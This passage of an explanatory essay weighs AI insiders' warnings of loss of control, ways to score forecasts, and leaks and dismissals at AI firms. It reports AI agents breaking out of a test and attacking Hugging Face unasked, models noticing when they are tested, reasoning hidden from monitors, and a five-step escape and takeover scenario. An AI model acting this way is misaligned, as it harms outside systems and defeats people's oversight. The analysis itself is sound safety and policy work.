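Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He stayed four months and found its safety efforts sincere.

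In his resignation posts, Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and builds its own successors. He wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to reach superintelligence first. International Business Times Australia's *(VIDEO) Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill* quotes the posts at length.

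Coxon argued that both companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build these systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake.

He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, but he still holds equity in OpenAI. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Giving up the Anthropic equity is good evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right. His OpenAI equity could give him a reason to damage a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly.

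In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The employees who complained about GPT-4o's testing described a specific week and launch. Coxon did not allege that Anthropic had skipped any step, so an auditor has no launch record to check. His charge that the company is acting irresponsibly depends mostly on his forecast of where the race will lead.

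Outsiders could quickly check Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* reports that a second Anthropic research leader, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believe human extinction, or something similarly bad, could happen in the next few years. These replies confirm that senior staff share the fear, but not that it is justified.

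These forecasts concern future models. Coxon told CNN that there was "no risk of extinction" at present, because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Hubinger also called the risk from current models low, as did Anthropic in its August assessment, though with less confidence than before. These statements are consistent with Coxon's warning, but no test of an existing model can directly confirm or refute a warning about future ones.

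### The New York testimony

Coxon repeated the warning to the New York City Council on 5 October, at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin. Boston 25 News quotes him as saying that "on the current path" he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", which "could end in human extinction". CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that he also said AI systems were close to being able to do the research needed to improve themselves.

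Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that the AI companies' representatives testified under oath. It is unclear from press accounts of the hearing whether Coxon did, but an oath makes little difference for a forecast. Witnesses under oath can be punished for statements they know to be false, but not for sincere predictions that turn out wrong.

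Nobody could score the forecast as he worded it, partly because it has no deadline. It also applies only to the current path, so if governments or companies slow development down, there will be no way to tell whether he was right. "Loses control" might mean that people permanently lose the power to direct their own affairs, or something as limited as the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without the company's knowledge. He said only that extinction "could" happen.

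Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 things "could be out of control already", and told WIRED that his colleagues' consensus was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". If things are still under control at the end of 2027, that would not contradict the first forecast, because he said only that they could be out of control by then.

The companies' representatives were no more precise. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Menin began her questions to the executives with the probability of worst-case scenarios. When she asked them to quantify that risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that she did not know and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. Dwyer had a point, since even a 1% chance of human extinction justifies very expensive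 precautions. But legislators choosing between a short pause and a permanent ban need some estimate of the risk, and if a company never gives one, nobody can later show that the company was wrong.

### What an insider's forecast adds

Researchers at an AI company see the results of unreleased models, sometimes months before the public does. Those who work on pretraining also use small training runs to predict how larger models will perform. This makes their forecasts about the next year or so of technical progress useful. Coxon could also describe from experience how models behave under testing, and told Axios that models recognising a test was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

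Inside knowledge is less useful for predicting a catastrophe, which also depends on whether governments intervene, competitors cooperate and researchers find a way to control much more capable systems. Hubinger is well placed to say that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence yet, but neither he nor Coxon can know whether anyone will have such a plan in 2029.

It is also unclear how much private information Coxon's forecast contains. Gizmodo reports that he acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe. His resignation is therefore not strong new evidence for someone who had already taken those leaders' published warnings into account.

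Public warnings are harder to interpret because the researchers who speak out may not be representative of their colleagues. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers think a catastrophe is more likely than not, and that five of them resign and speak out, while only one of the other 950 does. Five of the six researchers the public hears from would then hold a view that 95% of the company's researchers did not share. Insiders' views can also be skewed the other way, since people who think AI is too dangerous to build may never take the job, and those who stay have a financial reason to believe that the work is safe enough.

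Fortune (2026) notes that several researchers had resigned from AI laboratories with similar warnings in the previous few years, but that most of the criticism had targeted OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic when they supported Coxon, so the concern is not limited to people who leave. But they also chose to speak, and their posts don't show how many colleagues disagreed.

Agreement among many colleagues also counts for less than agreement among the same number of independent people. If n people make equally reliable estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 people are equivalent to about two independent people. Researchers who read the same papers, see the same internal results and talk to each other every day could easily have errors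 that closely correlated. Coxon gave a possible example when he said he thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

Marks wrote that, in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Senior staff may be more worried because they know more. But people who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, so some of its most senior staff were probably worried before seeing any of its results. A company could separate these explanations by asking a random sample of employees for anonymous forecasts every year and tracking how their answers change after they gain access to new information.

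### How to score a dated prediction

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each prediction, the scorer takes the forecaster's probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The forecaster's score is the average of these squares. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

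The table shows scores for two imaginary forecasters on events from 2026. Both gave their probabilities in January. Forecaster A expects rapid change, and forecaster B does not.

| Prediction | A | B | Did it happen? | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes the UK institute's simulated network attack at least once by the end of May | 80% | 40% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
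| A model completes it in at least 9 of 10 attempts by the end of May | 50% | 10% | No | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI agents break out of a test and attack another company by the end of July | 60% | 10% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| The US Congress makes safety tests for AI models compulsory by the end of September | 30% | 5% | No | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | **0.135** | **0.296** |

Forecaster A scores clearly better, although B was closer to the truth on two of the four questions. B's largest penalty came from giving only a 10% chance to an attack that happened. Four predictions are far too few to show that A is the better forecaster, particularly because the same rapid progress could have helped A on several of them.

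The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance. If she says 60%, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If she says 90% to get more attention, her expected score worsens to 0.33. An insider who exaggerates in interviews faces no such penalty unless somebody records the number and scores it.

Coxon could turn his warning into predictions that others can score. For instance, he could give a probability that by 31 December 2027 at least one AI company will report that it went 24 hours without being able to shut down one of its own models. This prediction would test only a small part of his view, but it would have a deadline and a clear answer.

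### Why forecasts of catastrophe are different

Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming year and another gives 1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The year passes without a catastrophe. The first person had given this outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the observer should multiply the odds in favour of the first person by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. This lowers the probability that the first person's estimate was the better one only slightly, from 50% to about 48%.

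If both people repeated their forecasts every year, it would take about 24 years without the event to bring the odds down to one in ten. Over those years, someone who forecast a 10% chance every year would have a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent.

Hubinger's estimate is even harder to test because it covers ten years. If he had said exactly 10% and a critic had said 1% for the same decade, ten years without the event would lower the odds favoring his forecast over the critic's by 9%. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, the first year without the event would lower those odds by about 1%.

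Coxon's forecast to the council of "more likely than not" is bold enough to test, but it lacks the deadline that a test requires. If one forecaster gave at least a 50% chance of losing control by 2030, another gave 1%, and control was not lost by then, the odds favoring the first forecaster over the second would fall by about half or more.

If a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it, so the public can only see such forecasts fail or remain open. A record of nothing but failures is therefore weaker evidence that extinction forecasts are unreliable than the same record would be for earthquake forecasts.

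### The records that exist

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who helped organise the Right to Warn letter, now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 he and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Because the scenario is unusually specific, the group has been able to grade its early predictions against events.

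The group first estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later said "more like 75%". At those rates, a development the scenario placed 24 months after publication would arrive after about 37 or 32 months, respectively. This is a respectable result for such an aggressive forecast, and the group deserves credit for publishing it. But the group graded its own work, and someone else might have chosen other measures. A scenario also describes a single path without giving a probability for each step, so it cannot be given a Brier score.

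William Saunders told the Senate in September 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, could arrive in "as little as three years". Reporter.gr says OpenAI told journalists in early September 2026 that its latest model already represented AGI. If so, AGI took two years, but OpenAI benefits from making that claim, and its truth depends heavily on how AGI is defined. If September 2027 passes without a system that everyone accepts as AGI, Saunders still will not have been wrong, because he gave the shortest time he thought plausible rather than a probability.

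Insiders who expected fast progress have still done better than many outsiders assumed they would. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and from people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Sounding extreme is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a forecast about what AI will soon be able to do.

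### From capability to catastrophe

Being right about capabilities does not show that someone is probably right about extinction too. Many people who expect rapid progress also expect developers to keep control of it, so rapid progress fits both views.

Suppose an observer starts with a 40% chance that progress will be slow and harmless, a 50% chance that it will be fast but under control, and a 10% chance that it will be fast and end in catastrophe. If progress then turns out to be fast, the first possibility is ruled out and the chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to about 17%. Sceptics who had counted on slow progress should be more worried. But control is still five times as likely as catastrophe, because the speed of progress gives no information about which of the two will follow.

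An observer needs evidence about behaviour to tell them apart. Coxon pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, saying that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems "entirely of their own accord", and called such events "warning shots". These events are more relevant to his forecast than a high score in mathematics because they show models doing harmful things that nobody asked for, but they still fall well short of the outcome he fears. OpenAI contained those agents, and no incident so far shows that people would be unable to contain a more capable system.

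Forecasters could make this evidence more useful by predicting such incidents before they happen. If people who expect a loss of control gave higher probabilities to escapes, concealed reasoning and failed shutdowns than their critics did, and the incidents then happened at the higher rate, that would be evidence that the people who expected them understand AI systems better. Incidents picked out afterwards because they fit a view are much weaker evidence.

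### The sceptics' case

Some critics suspect a commercial motive. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, was "shocked" by the statements from Anthropic's staff but told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as both companies approached stock market listings. Warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful. A commercial motive fits Coxon poorly, since he gave up his Anthropic equity and asked for a slowdown. It fits Hubinger only a little better, because a company preparing to sell shares gains nothing obvious when a senior employee says it has no plan for its most serious problem.

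A more serious objection is that the numbers have no sound basis. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from known physical laws. Forecasts of extinction by AI rely on personal judgment because there are no past cases and no accepted theory. Hubinger presented his 10% as what he personally thought.

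The objection is right that a figure such as 10% can support very little. Nobody could show that it is more accurate than 5% or 20%, and a law that depended on the exact number would be bad. But the same lack of evidence undermines a confident estimate of nearly zero. Insiders' forecasts are a good reason to examine the danger, though not a good basis for choosing a precise probability.

The forecast also depends on five steps. AI must first become capable of improving itself without much human help, and the improvement must then continue for long enough to produce superintelligence. That system must have harmful aims, escape control and succeed against everyone who tries to stop it. A sceptic who gives each step a 50% chance, given the ones before it, arrives at about 3%, as with the five conditions for misuse. Someone who gives each step 90% arrives at 59%, close to Coxon's "more likely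 than not". Much of the disagreement therefore comes from modest differences at each step. It would help if insiders published their estimates for each step, since outsiders can test the early ones within a few years.

### Exxon's climate forecasts

Outsiders have already checked one company's internal forecasts of danger against decades of events. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected every available global warming projection that scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, recorded between 1977 and 2003 in internal documents and scientific papers. They compared the projections with the temperatures that followed. A climate projection can be wrong simply because it assumes the wrong level of greenhouse gases, so they also ran a test that adjusted for the difference between assumed and actual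 levels.

Depending on the test, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Supran and his colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect projection and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures would not change. If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a scientist had projected 0.15°C, the score would be 75%, because the error would be a quarter of the error from assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged between 67% and 75%.

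These projections could be scored because they had numbers and dates, and because other people measured the temperature. The scientists also wrote them down long before anyone knew the result, so nobody could adjust them afterwards. Coxon's testimony is on record but has none of the other advantages. AI companies probably do hold similar forecasts, namely their pretraining teams' predictions of how a new model will perform, made before they train it. An auditor with access to those predictions could score them within months.

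Exxon's scientists were about as accurate as independent academic and government scientists. Their forecasts matter mainly because they show what the company had been told, which an equally accurate forecast from an outsider could not show. If AI is similar, an insider's prediction may be no more reliable than a good outsider's, but an internal memo containing it would still be valuable evidence of what managers knew.

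The comparison is limited because Exxon's scientists projected temperature, using physical principles that were already well understood. Predicting how much damage a given amount of warming would do was a separate and harder problem, and a good skill score for temperature does not measure success at it. A laboratory's forecast of a model's abilities resembles the temperature projection, but Coxon's forecast concerns damage, and no comparable body of theory connects a model's abilities to the damage that would follow.

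## What bulk documents add to testimony

Exxon's scientists recorded their projections decades before anyone could check them, so historians did not have to rely on retired executives' memories. A former employee who testifies about a meeting years later may have forgotten part of it or may see it differently because of later events. Records written at the time avoid that problem, and a large set of them may also contain evidence that the person who copied them never noticed.

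### What a witness cannot supply

Records preserve exact wording, which readers need in order to see what a summary has changed. Lawfare quotes Facebook's analysts as estimating that the company "may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement. The article's own summary, that 95% of hate speech stays on Facebook, is close but leaves out "may" and "as little as", which show that the analysts were giving a low estimate.

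Bulk documents can also supply detailed figures that few witnesses could recall. Haugen could say from experience that Facebook neglected other countries, but the files allowed the Wall Street Journal to report that Facebook spent 3.2 million hours on misinformation in 2020, with only 13% of that time on content from outside the United States. TIME's *Inside Frances Haugen’s Decision to Take on Facebook* repeats these figures and includes the company's reply that it had dedicated teams for countries at risk. That may be true, but the company didn't dispute the 13% figure in its reply.

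Dates and names matter most when the question is what managers knew. If a witness says "the executives knew," others can dispute which executives and when. Béjar's email of October 2021 settles most of that dispute because it has a date and a list of recipients. The recipients can no longer say that nobody told them, though the email does not prove that they read it.

Records can also cover a period before the witness arrived. Haugen joined Facebook in 2019, but her files go back to 2016, according to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*. She could not have testified from memory about those first three years.

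### The Haugen set

Published descriptions of the set's size differ because some writers count images and others count documents. GIJN reports that a Harvard laboratory received roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 internal documents from the leak. If the images are photographs of those documents, each document has about 25 on average. Harvard Magazine's *Facebook's Failures* (2024) refers to "more than 20,000 internal documents", most of them from Haugen, but this figure is probably the number of images.

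Haugen copied the files by browsing Workplace, Facebook's internal social network, and photographing her screen with her phone. Her lawyers said downloads or screenshots would have been more likely to raise suspicion, according to Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook* (2021). They also said a large share of Facebook's staff could open most, if not all, of the same files.

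TIME reports that she chose documents partly by tracing the careers of colleagues she admired on the company's integrity teams, which worked on keeping users safe. Many of these colleagues had left in frustration. She collected their slide decks, research briefs and policy proposals, along with other documents she came across. The work reminded her of preparing folders of evidence for school debates.

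Haugen chose her reporter just as carefully. Deccan Herald's *Inside the big Facebook leak* reports that she "auditioned" Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal and picked him partly because he was less sensationalist than others. The Journal ran 11 major articles. Once 17 American news organisations and a separate European group had the same files, reporters with different interests found other stories in them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described a test account in India that filled with violent anti-Muslim propaganda.

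Researchers and the public had to wait longer than Congress and the media to see the documents. Gizmodo Australia announced the release of the first 28 and reported on a poll that Facebook commissioned soon after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, in which most Americans held Facebook at least partly responsible. In October 2023 Harvard opened FBarchive, a searchable collection with a glossary of Facebook's internal jargon.

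Haugen is unlikely to have studied all 20,000 images closely, since looking at each one for a minute would take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Later readers found plenty in them that had little to do with her main charge about profit and safety. New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023) describes a thread in which the chief technology officer asked staff what was slowing them down. One employee answered that problems had to fail spectacularly before anyone took an interest in fixing them, because the company rewarded heroes more than people who prevented emergencies. Nearly 900 colleagues "liked" the answer. In another thread, from 2018, staff discussed whether political spammers in Macedonia had links to Russian information operations, and one admitted that Facebook could do almost nothing to prove a link if the two groups didn't work together on its services.

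### How far testimony and records should move a reader

The difference between a witness and a record can be put in numbers. All of those below are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company knowingly hid a danger. To update on new evidence, the reader multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

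| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| An insider testifies that the company hid the danger | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| A dated internal record shows it | 15 | 15 to 4 | 79% |
| Both, if independent | 3 × 15 = 45 | 45 to 4 | 92% |

A witness's testimony has a lower likelihood ratio than an incriminating memo because honest companies also have employees who misunderstand a decision or resent their manager. They are much less likely to have a dated memo in which executives agree to hide a danger.

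The last row says "if independent" because multiplying the ratios is correct only if the record and the testimony would not tend to turn up together for some reason other than the claim being true. A leaker's account of her own documents fails that test. If she believes the claim only because she read the memo, she would repeat it whether the memo was right or wrong, so anyone who has already read the memo learns nothing more from her. Her testimony therefore has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 79%.

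Most leakers know something that is not in their files. If this leaker also attended a meeting about the danger, her memory of it might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability to 85%.

Haugen's evidence was similarly mixed. She had not worked on teenage mental health, so her testimony on it mostly reported what she had read and added little to the slides. But she had helped manage a project on misinformation in countries without fact-checkers. She told TIME that everyone on the team was a new hire, that she lacked the data scientists she needed, and that an engineering manager told her not to be so negative. Readers can add this first-hand evidence to whatever the files show about the same work.

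A witness can also tell readers what an abbreviation meant, whether anyone took a proposal seriously, or where to look for the reply. Such testimony makes the documents easier to interpret, even when it isn't separate proof of the claim.

### How a leaked set can mislead

Zuckerberg complained to investors in October 2021 that critics were using leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but even genuine documents can be misleading when they are used selectively.

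Suppose a company's staff write 10,000 posts about a product. If the product is dangerous, 15 in every 1,000 posts call it dangerous. If it is safe, one in every 1,000 still does, because some employees are mistaken or angry. A randomly chosen post that calls the product dangerous is therefore strong evidence, since such a post is 15 times as likely if the product is dangerous. But a leaker who searches all 10,000 would find about 150 such posts if the product were dangerous and about 10 if it were safe. She could almost certainly publish five alarming posts in either case, so those five show very little unless readers also know how many she found.

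A bulk release lets readers start to count how often something appears in the documents. But those counts are representative only if the leaker copied everything or took a random sample, and Haugen did neither. She followed people who had left in frustration, so she probably collected more criticism than a random sample would have contained. This bias matters a great deal for claims about what Facebook's staff generally thought, but less for research decks, because readers can judge a survey by its method regardless of who chose it.

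A draft or a junior employee's opinion can also look like company policy when a newspaper publishes it under the company's name. The 900 likes show that many people shared a complaint, but the question had invited complaints, and the answer was not a company decision. The set also includes the exit memo of nearly 7,000 words by Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who left Facebook in 2020. Zhang wrote that the job of spotting and stopping government-run influence campaigns had fallen mainly to her, and that when she asked for help, the company told her it had no resources to spare. The memo establishes what she said and when, but it is still one person's account, and writing it down did not make it more accurate than spoken testimony.

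Her managers may have answered such complaints in a meeting, by phone or in an email that Haugen couldn't open. Without the reply, a reader can't tell whether the managers ignored a warning, investigated it and found it wrong, or fixed the problem a week later.

The set also covers only Facebook's side of events that had many causes. In CSMaP's *Academic researchers need access to the Facebook Papers*, researchers warned that a full analysis of the Capitol attack would also have to consider traditional media and political leaders. They asked for the papers and any internal research behind them. With the underlying data, they could repeat an analysis rather than rely on a slide's summary.

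Redaction removes still more information. Gizmodo set up a committee of independent experts before publishing, because the files contained private details about low-level employees and users, and described methods that Facebook used against sex trafficking and voter manipulation. Those are good reasons to redact, but readers who can't see the methods can't judge whether they were adequate. FBarchive hides the names of ordinary engineers and keeps those of top executives, which is a sensible compromise if the main question is what the leadership knew.

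### Leaks and discovery

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records, fills some of these gaps. A leaker can copy only the files she has access to, but a court can order a company to search its executives' email. These records usually include the replies, and lawyers can question the people who wrote them under oath. If one side shows a jury a misleading fragment, the other can show the jury the rest of the exchange.

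| | Leak | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what leaves the company | The leaker | The company's lawyers, under rules and search terms that the other side can challenge in court |
| What is likely to be missing | Files the leaker couldn't open; replies | Confidential legal advice; anything outside the lawsuit's subject |
| Who decides what the public sees | The leaker, journalists and archivists | Lawyers on both sides, who choose exhibits, and the judge, who can seal them |
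| When it can happen | At any time | Only after somebody has sued, and usually after the case survives early challenges |

When documents come out through discovery, the plaintiffs' lawyers, rather than a leaker, choose what to quote. They may read millions of pages and quote a few hundred sentences, all chosen to help their case. Project Mercury, for instance, is known mainly through such sentences. The company can respond by quoting other passages, but it may prefer to keep the whole file sealed.

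In 2019 journalists published leaked discovery records from a lawsuit that the app developer Six4Three had brought against Facebook. Firstpost's *Facebook used user data as a weapon against rivals* (2019) puts them at 7,000 pages. The developer was suing over access to user data, so the stories that followed were about data and competitors. A reader who found little evidence in those pages about teenagers' mental health should not have drawn any conclusion from that.

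Leaks have the advantage of speed, and people can learn from them that they have a reason to sue. Without Haugen's files, many of the lawyers now demanding Meta's research would not have known what to ask for.

### How a leak changes the records that follow

After the press publishes leaked documents, employees may write differently and their employer may change who can read internal documents. One former employee told the Washington Post in October 2021 that Facebook had begun to limit access to documents. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokesperson, said the company was balancing openness with "sharing relevant information and maintaining focus".

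Jason Sattizahn, the former Meta researcher who accused the company of erasing data, told the Senate in written answers that company lawyers reviewed research on subjects Meta considered sensitive at every stage. He wrote that they blocked some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the resulting knowledge, and changed others to collect less incriminating data. They also decided how researchers could analyse data and who inside the company could see the findings. With rare exceptions, he said, lawyers edited the results of every report he published after the Haugen disclosures.

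He gave one example in detail. After his research found that virtual reality was causing emotional and psychological harm to some users, particularly women, a lawyer demanded that he remove all survey questions about emotion or psychological well-being. When he objected, he recalled, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

Meta disputes this. According to a question from Senator Marsha Blackburn, the company denied that lawyers could approve or reject research projects and said lawyers never edited results. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Lever said privacy rules required the company to delete information about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent, and that the whistleblowers had stitched their examples together to fit "a predetermined and false narrative".

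The count of 180 studies doesn't settle the matter, because Sattizahn never claimed that Meta had stopped all research. He wrote that he and five fellow whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies under the restrictions he describes. On deletion, he replied that the mother in the disputed interview had given consent and that the researchers had collected nothing that could identify her child. The privacy argument may still be sincere, since cautious lawyers often delete more than the law requires.

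Sattizahn's own evidence varies in strength. He and the other five gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of records, and he cites numbered exhibits for several claims. Congressional staff can check, for instance, his claim that an internal presentation on opening virtual reality to children aged 10 to 12 mentioned both pressure from regulators and the expected growth in users. His account of the lawyer's remark, in contrast, rests on his memory of a conversation. The best evidence on editing would be the version history of his reports, which would show each text before and after legal review.

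If Sattizahn is right, the absence of any record of harm is weaker evidence of safety in files from after 2021 than in earlier ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers who found a serious harm used to record it 80% of the time and now do so only 20% of the time. An investigator who starts with a 50% suspicion and finds no such record should lower it to about 17% if the files are older, but only to about 44% if they are newer. Any company that discourages its staff from writing things down therefore weakens its later defence that its files contain no evidence of harm.

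### Why AI insiders have released few documents

No AI laboratory has had a leak comparable to Haugen's. One reason is that safety evidence is harder to separate from trade secrets in AI than in social media. A slide about teenagers' body image would not help a competitor build Instagram. Some of the sharpest AI safety disputes of 2026, however, concerned new model designs, especially ones that let a model reason at length while writing down fewer of its steps. An employee could hardly prove that such a design is difficult to monitor without revealing something about it. Even Anthropic's agreement to give the evaluation group METR "employee-like access" excludes model architectures, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

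Some records would also be dangerous to publish, because the log of a successful biology or hacking test may contain the steps that worked. Gizmodo needed a committee to remove sensitive methods from Facebook's files, and an employee acting alone would find it much harder to judge which details of a weapons-related test are safe to publish.

Confidentiality terms add a personal risk. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' shares at risk. Haugen could take her files to the SEC, but someone who fears a future catastrophe may have no comparable regulator to go to.

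Insiders at AI companies also have less opportunity to leak documents. Facebook employed more than 58,000 people when Haugen decided to act, and many of them could open the files she copied. At OpenAI, a researcher shared a proposal about monitoring in a channel with about two dozen colleagues. If a document from such a channel reaches a newspaper, the company has few suspects.

Many AI insiders also believe in their employer's purpose and want to change the company from within. They may see a leak as a betrayal, or worry that it will help a less careful competitor. Haugen wanted to help Facebook too, but by the time she began copying documents, she had concluded that the company would not change without public pressure.

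AI developers already publish much of what a leaker might offer. Saunders could cite an alarming result to the Senate because OpenAI had published it in a system card. But system cards mostly contain test results. Developers rarely publish staff objections, the reasons for overruling them, or records of who approved a launch, and those documents would settle most complaints about rushed testing.

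### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of passing information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. He had helped METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation.

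The inquiry followed an article in The Information on 1 September, which claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. The company fired all three a week later.

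OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company added that its investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". OpenAI did not say what the breach was. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal for such conversations, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

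The letter was an appeal to OpenAI's oversight committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the article's source and say it undermined their work towards an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable. Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information. Balesni says he had permission to speak with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says she had asked the company to remove her access to an executive's inbox before she accidentally opened a sensitive email in it, which she reported within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

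Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him only that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its models think. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". But the researchers say they did not disclose any confidential information.

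Safety advocacy alone is unlikely to explain the dismissals. The letter says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed most of them. But advocacy could still have contributed if the researchers broke a rule about approved channels that the company would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. OpenAI has used the same ground for dismissal before, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

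For now, outsiders have only competing testimony. The written policy that applied in August, Balesni's permission to speak with Greenblatt and OpenAI's treatment of other staff who used Signal would show which account is closer to the truth. The messages might have helped most. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and he is right when the aim is to protect secrets from hackers. But any messages that have disappeared can no longer clear or incriminate the researchers.

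The dismissals may also affect how much outsiders learn by other means. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI said it was completing contracts with the outside assessors it had promised to place inside the company. These assessors could read internal records without a leak, but they would still need permission to publish. After OpenAI ran a trial of the arrangement, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

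## Gaps between public statements and internal knowledge

OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagree about records that mostly only the company holds. An insider needs less evidence to prove a gap between what a company said publicly and what its own records show it knew at the time. Two dated texts about the same claim are enough, if the person who made the public statement had seen the internal one. The insider doesn't have to prove that a product injured anyone or predict what a future model will do. Outsiders can therefore often verify this kind of allegation better than most others, but several well-known examples look weaker when the two texts are compared.

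### The two-text checklist

An outsider can test a claimed gap in six steps:

1. Find the exact public words, their date and the question they answered. Paraphrases often change the claim.
2. Find the internal text and its date, with enough of the surrounding discussion to tell a finding from a guess.
3. Check that both texts concern the same product, people, period and measure. If they don't, both may be true.
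4. Check that the internal text came first. If the speaker learned the facts later, the most anyone can say is that he should have corrected himself.
5. Show that the speaker, or someone who drafted or approved the statement, had received the internal text.
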